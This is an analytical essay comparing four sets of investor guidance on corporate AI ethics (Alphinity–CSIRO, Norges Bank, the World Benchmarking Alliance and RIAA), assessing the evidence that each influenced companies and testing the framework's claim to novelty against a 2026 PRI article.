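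The World Benchmarking Alliance publishes free rankings of large companies by their contribution to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. Its Digital Inclusion Benchmark scores 200 technology companies on matters such as access to technology, digital skills and ethical innovation. In September 2022 the Alliance launched a coalition of investors and civil society groups, which at first aimed only to get technology companies to publish ethical principles for AI. According to the Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025), the coalition now also asks companies to disclose who oversees their AI, how they apply their principles to particular products, and how they assess the effects of AI on human rights. By November 2025 the coalition had 64 investors managing a combined $11.3 trillion.

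RIAA is a network of more than 500 investment organisations and advisers in Australia and New Zealand. On 1 May 2024, within days of the framework's launch, RIAA (2024) released a toolkit on AI and human rights. Members of its human rights working group wrote the toolkit after people at RIAA's 2023 conference raised concerns about digital technology. It explains the subject to investors new to it, with case studies, methods for understanding the risks and strategies for engagement. One of the project's two leaders came from Aware Super, a pension fund with 1.1 million members. A large asset owner was therefore involved in the toolkit from the start, whereas the framework's investors all came from one asset manager.

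| | Alphinity–CSIRO framework | Norges Bank | World Benchmarking Alliance | RIAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | Investors, with companies as a second audience | Company boards | Large technology companies and the investors who press them | Investors, including beginners |
| Main norms | Australia's AI Ethics Principles and the risk categories of the EU's AI Act | UN and OECD standards for business conduct, OECD and UNESCO principles for AI | Human rights standards and the Sustainable Development Goals | Human rights |
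| Scoring | Investors score any company themselves | No published AI score | The Alliance scores 200 companies | RIAA does not rate companies |
| What companies should publish | An AI policy and related metrics | How their AI works and where people encounter it | Principles, oversight, implementation and human rights assessments | Depends on the human rights risks the investor finds |
| Leverage | Whatever the investor holds | Meetings, votes and the threat of selling | A public ranking and a coalition of investors | Whatever the investor holds |

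The choice of norms affects which issues an investor notices. Norges Bank, the Alliance and RIAA all put human rights near the centre of their guidance. Alphinity and CSIRO also included human rights, but reported that the subject had not come up as a concern in their company interviews, where data privacy and cyber security dominated. International standards are also easier to apply across countries. A French or Brazilian company has probably made some commitment to the UN's principles on business and human rights, but has little reason to know Australia's eight AI principles.

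Norges Bank has the most direct leverage of the four. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Responsible investment Government Pension Fund Global 2023* describes early research on the fund's practice of announcing votes in advance. The research found that when the fund said it would oppose a proposal, the share of votes against rose by 3 percentage points on average. Norges Bank Investment Management reported in February 2026 that in 2025 the fund voted against directors at 35 companies with heightened sustainability risks and decided to sell or avoid 58 companies on risk grounds. AI is not among its categories for those 58 decisions. Smith Ihenacho stressed that the fund is a minority shareholder and does not dictate how companies operate.

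### One company, four verdicts

Roughly speaking, many of the companies in the framework's research had board oversight of AI and an internal AI policy that they had not published.

Under the framework, the company loses one point out of ten for lacking a public policy. It could still score 9 and count as strong, though the investor would ask it to publish the policy.

Norges Bank would probably be fairly satisfied on this point. Tangen and Smith Ihenacho wanted a policy that the board oversees, but did not explicitly ask companies to publish it. The fund would then ask harder questions. In the Cyprus Mail's *Companies need more AI competency at board level, Norway's wealth fund says* (2024), Smith Ihenacho said that directors should know whether their company is high or low risk, where customers encounter its AI and whether the company is open about this. A board that had approved a policy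 but not followed up on it would struggle to answer. The company would also need to show evidence of an independent check of its systems.

A company with a good internal AI policy but no public principles would fail the World Benchmarking Alliance's most basic test, because the Alliance's researchers look for public principles. The company could easily pass by putting a page of general principles on its website and keeping the policy private. The Alliance recognises this problem and calls principles a "safe" disclosure. The Alphinity–CSIRO framework is stricter, since it expects the published policy to deal with ethics, company values, testing and transparency.

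An investor following RIAA's approach would instead start with the people the AI affects. RIAA's co-chief executive, Estelle Parker, advised investors to prioritise the most serious human rights issues in their portfolios. The investor would therefore ask harder questions of an insurer that uses AI to set prices than of a miner that uses it to schedule repairs, regardless of which company had published a policy.

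The same company could therefore be rated "strong" under the framework and fail the Alliance's test. An investor learns less about the company's behaviour from the Alliance's test, but its results are much harder to manipulate because anyone can check whether a web page exists.

### What Norges Bank's campaign achieved

Norges Bank Investment Management said it had shared its view with the boards of 60 of its largest holdings, which made up under 1% of the more than 8,800 companies it owned but a much larger share of its money. It also reported that AI came up in 631 company meetings in 2023, up from 177 in 2022.

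The jump is weak evidence that the fund's view had any effect. ChatGPT had made AI a common topic in boardrooms, and the fund did not publish its view until August. The count also covers any discussion of AI, so it probably includes many conversations about chip sales and cost savings. A year after publication, Smith Ihenacho told the interviewer that boards still needed to build a lot of competence.

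AI then seems to have become a lower priority for the fund, at least as a subject to raise with companies. It was one of the highlights of the 2023 report, but not of Norges Bank Investment Management's *Responsible investment Government Pension Fund Global 2024*. The report on 2025 breaks down the fund's meetings by 21 governance and sustainability topics, and AI is not among them. The closest topic is data privacy, with 16 meetings, though some discussions of AI are presumably counted in the "other" categories. Most of that report's discussion of AI concerns the fund's own use of it, such as using language models to screen new holdings for links to forced labour or fraud.

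The fund had made the effects of digital technology on children a priority in its 2023 work. That strand did lead to guidance on how companies should report on children's rights online, which the fund and UNICEF launched in 2025.

The fund has also shown how an investor can test its own influence. It compared 59 companies that it had pressed to adopt net zero targets with two groups of similar companies that it had not pressed. Of the 59, 17% adopted science-based targets, a higher rate than in either comparison group. Neither the fund nor Alphinity has published a similar test for AI.

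### What the Alliance's coalition achieved

The World Benchmarking Alliance comes closer to having such a comparison, but its best-known figure should be interpreted carefully. *Augmenting Ethical AI* (2023) reported that 19 of the 200 companies in the Alliance's benchmark had announced their first AI principles since the coalition's launch a year earlier. In total, 52 companies (26%) had public principles.

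Alphinity and CSIRO cited the Alliance's report as showing that "only 19 out of 200" companies had announced principles, and used it to support their finding that few companies publish their AI policies. They mistook the number of companies that had newly announced principles for the total, and so understated disclosure by almost two thirds. The mistake does not affect the framework's method, but it exaggerated the problem that the framework was meant to solve.

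The 19 newcomers are the Alliance's main evidence of influence. The Alliance wrote that its investors had led outreach to all 19, but this does not quite fit its other figures. The investors chose the 44 companies they contacted from the 150 in the 2021 benchmark, and five of the 19 newcomers only entered the benchmark in 2023. A safer count is that 14 of the 44 contacted companies published principles, or about a third, compared with five of the roughly 120 others without principles, or about 4%. The Alliance's claim would imply 19 of the 44 and none of the others.

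The gap between the companies the investors approached and the others is still large. The rise of ChatGPT and the prospect of European regulation cannot explain it on their own, since they affected both groups. But the investors chose whom to approach, and they may have favoured companies that were large, exposed to public criticism or already close to publishing. The World Benchmarking Alliance describes the link as a correlation, and adds that some companies privately confirmed that the coalition had prompted or sped up their decision. Outsiders can't check those conversations, but together with the correlation they are better evidence of influence than either Norges Bank or Alphinity has offered.

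More recent figures are less encouraging. The number of companies with public principles rose to 71 in September 2024, but only to 77 in the assessment released in January 2026. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall* counted nine newcomers in 2025, against 19 in 2024. The net rise was only six, which implies that about three companies dropped out of the count. Only 24 of the 200 companies explained how they govern AI internally, and none showed that it had carried out comprehensive human rights impact assessments of its AI. Progress has not sped up, although the coalition's number of investors has almost doubled since 2022.

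The largest companies are the hardest to reach. Since 2022, 52 of 76 companies have responded to the coalition and 31 have agreed to a meeting. Of the five biggest technology companies, only Microsoft was actively engaging in late 2025. Nvidia was among the notable chip companies that were not engaging, and Netflix did not respond. Yet both spoke to Alphinity, whose assets under management are a tiny fraction of the coalition's. The World Benchmarking Alliance similarly found that some telecoms companies ignored its investors but answered other investor groups. Companies' responses seem to depend on who asks and what they ask about, as well as how much money the investors manage.

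RIAA has released no comparable evidence. Its members represent $29 trillion in assets, which indicates the toolkit's potential reach but not how many investors opened it. RIAA also does not appear to have issued a newer edition.

There is little sign that Alphinity took part in any of these efforts. The Alliance's 2023 report lists 32 investors in the coalition, including the Australian managers Ausbil and Ethical Partners, but not Alphinity.

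### Was the framework the first of its kind?

Alphinity and CSIRO wrote in April 2024 that there was "no specific guidance for investors" on analysing the ESG threats and opportunities of AI. Read broadly, this was untrue. The World Benchmarking Alliance's investors had issued a joint statement on ethical AI two years earlier, and Norges Bank had set out its view eight months earlier. The Alliance's investors had also been asking companies how they define AI in their business, how ethics enters into its development and use, who oversees this, and whether they plan to publish principles. The Alliance printed those questions in the report that Alphinity and CSIRO cited.

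A narrower version of the claim is better supported. Norges Bank wrote for boards, and the World Benchmarking Alliance's questions were for technology companies. Neither gave investors a way to compare the environmental and social effects of AI use at, for example, a bank and a mining company. RIAA's toolkit came out just after the framework, so it does not count against a claim about earlier guidance.

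In August 2024 Lee and colleagues wrote that no other framework offered investors a practical toolkit. They supported this with a table comparing their framework with four others, in which only theirs covers all eight of Australia's AI principles and only theirs has a toolkit.

The framework's developers built it around the eight principles used in the comparison, so it was bound to do well on them. They also chose what to compare it with: two academic studies, a guide from the Responsible AI Institute and the World Economic Forum's *Responsible AI Playbook for Investors* (2024). The comparison leaves out guidance from Norges Bank, the World Benchmarking Alliance and RIAA.

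Norges Bank would have been awkward to include in the table, because Tangen and Smith Ihenacho touched on all eight principles in a statement that takes a few minutes to read. They even demanded that people have access to remedy when AI harms them, which is close to contestability, the principle that other guides most often miss. They went into far less depth than the framework's 42 questions, but the table only records whether a work covers a principle.

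The table is also unfair to the playbook. The World Economic Forum wrote it with an institute of CPP Investments, which manages Canada's national pension fund, and published it in June 2024. It advises investors to set rules for their own use of AI, look for risks across their portfolios, and then raise the subject with companies and outside fund managers. Lee and colleagues marked it as lacking accountability, although accountability is one of its listed principles and recurs in its advice on boards.

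The playbook also describes several toolkits, which is more damaging to the claim about them. Radical Ventures, a venture capital fund, offers a free tool that scores each risk at a start-up by likelihood and consequences. TechBetter's guidebook for venture investors has five steps, in a sequence close to the framework's own, which include rating a company's regulatory risk and the maturity of its responsible AI work. The World Economic Forum also points to a UN tool for institutional investors who want to question technology companies about human rights, and to an engagement guide from the International Corporate Governance Network, an investor body. Lee and colleagues cited the playbook, so they could have found all of these in it.

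The framework may well still have been the first free set of templates to let investors in listed shares in any sector screen AI uses, score governance and then ask detailed questions. The playbook's scoring tools are mostly for investors who buy start-ups or whole companies.

Investors may still find the toolkit harder to apply than the claim suggests. The paper supplies some of the details about materiality ratings that the framework report left out. Every weight is 1, a total of 2 or more is high, and a total below 1 is low. But it gives no numerical values for the ratings on the three factors. If the lowest rating on each factor counted as 1, every use of AI would score at least 3 and be rated high.

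### What investors now hear from the PRI

In a 2026 article for investors unsure where to begin, Thomas Abrams, head of human rights, social and governance issues at the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), recommended eight early steps. He advised investors to find out which AI systems a company uses and who on the board is accountable for them. He also advised them to check the company's risk management, its readiness for regulation, its human rights due diligence, and the energy and water its AI consumes. His other recommendations were to seek transparency about uses and safeguards, and to make sure that the company vets its technology suppliers.

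Such questions are still needed. Abrams cited an analysis of more than 3,000 US-listed companies, of which only about 8% disclosed any board oversight of AI.

The framework has questions on nearly all of these points, and an investor could use its templates to work through most of the list. But Abrams did not mention the framework. He listed Norges Bank as one of five investors that have published their approach, the Alliance's coalition as one of the resources that the PRI directs its members to, and RIAA's toolkit as one of five useful frameworks and tools. The PRI already knew the coalition well, having given it an award for its human rights work (PRI, 2025). It could also have heard about the framework, which Alphinity presented at the PRI's Toronto conference.

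The article is one staff member's selection, and it carries a disclaimer that posts do not necessarily represent the PRI's view. Abrams also works on human rights, which favours a toolkit with human rights in its title. Even so, RIAA's toolkit and the Alphinity–CSIRO framework came out in the same country within about a fortnight of each other, for much the same readers, and two years later the article listed the toolkit but not the framework.
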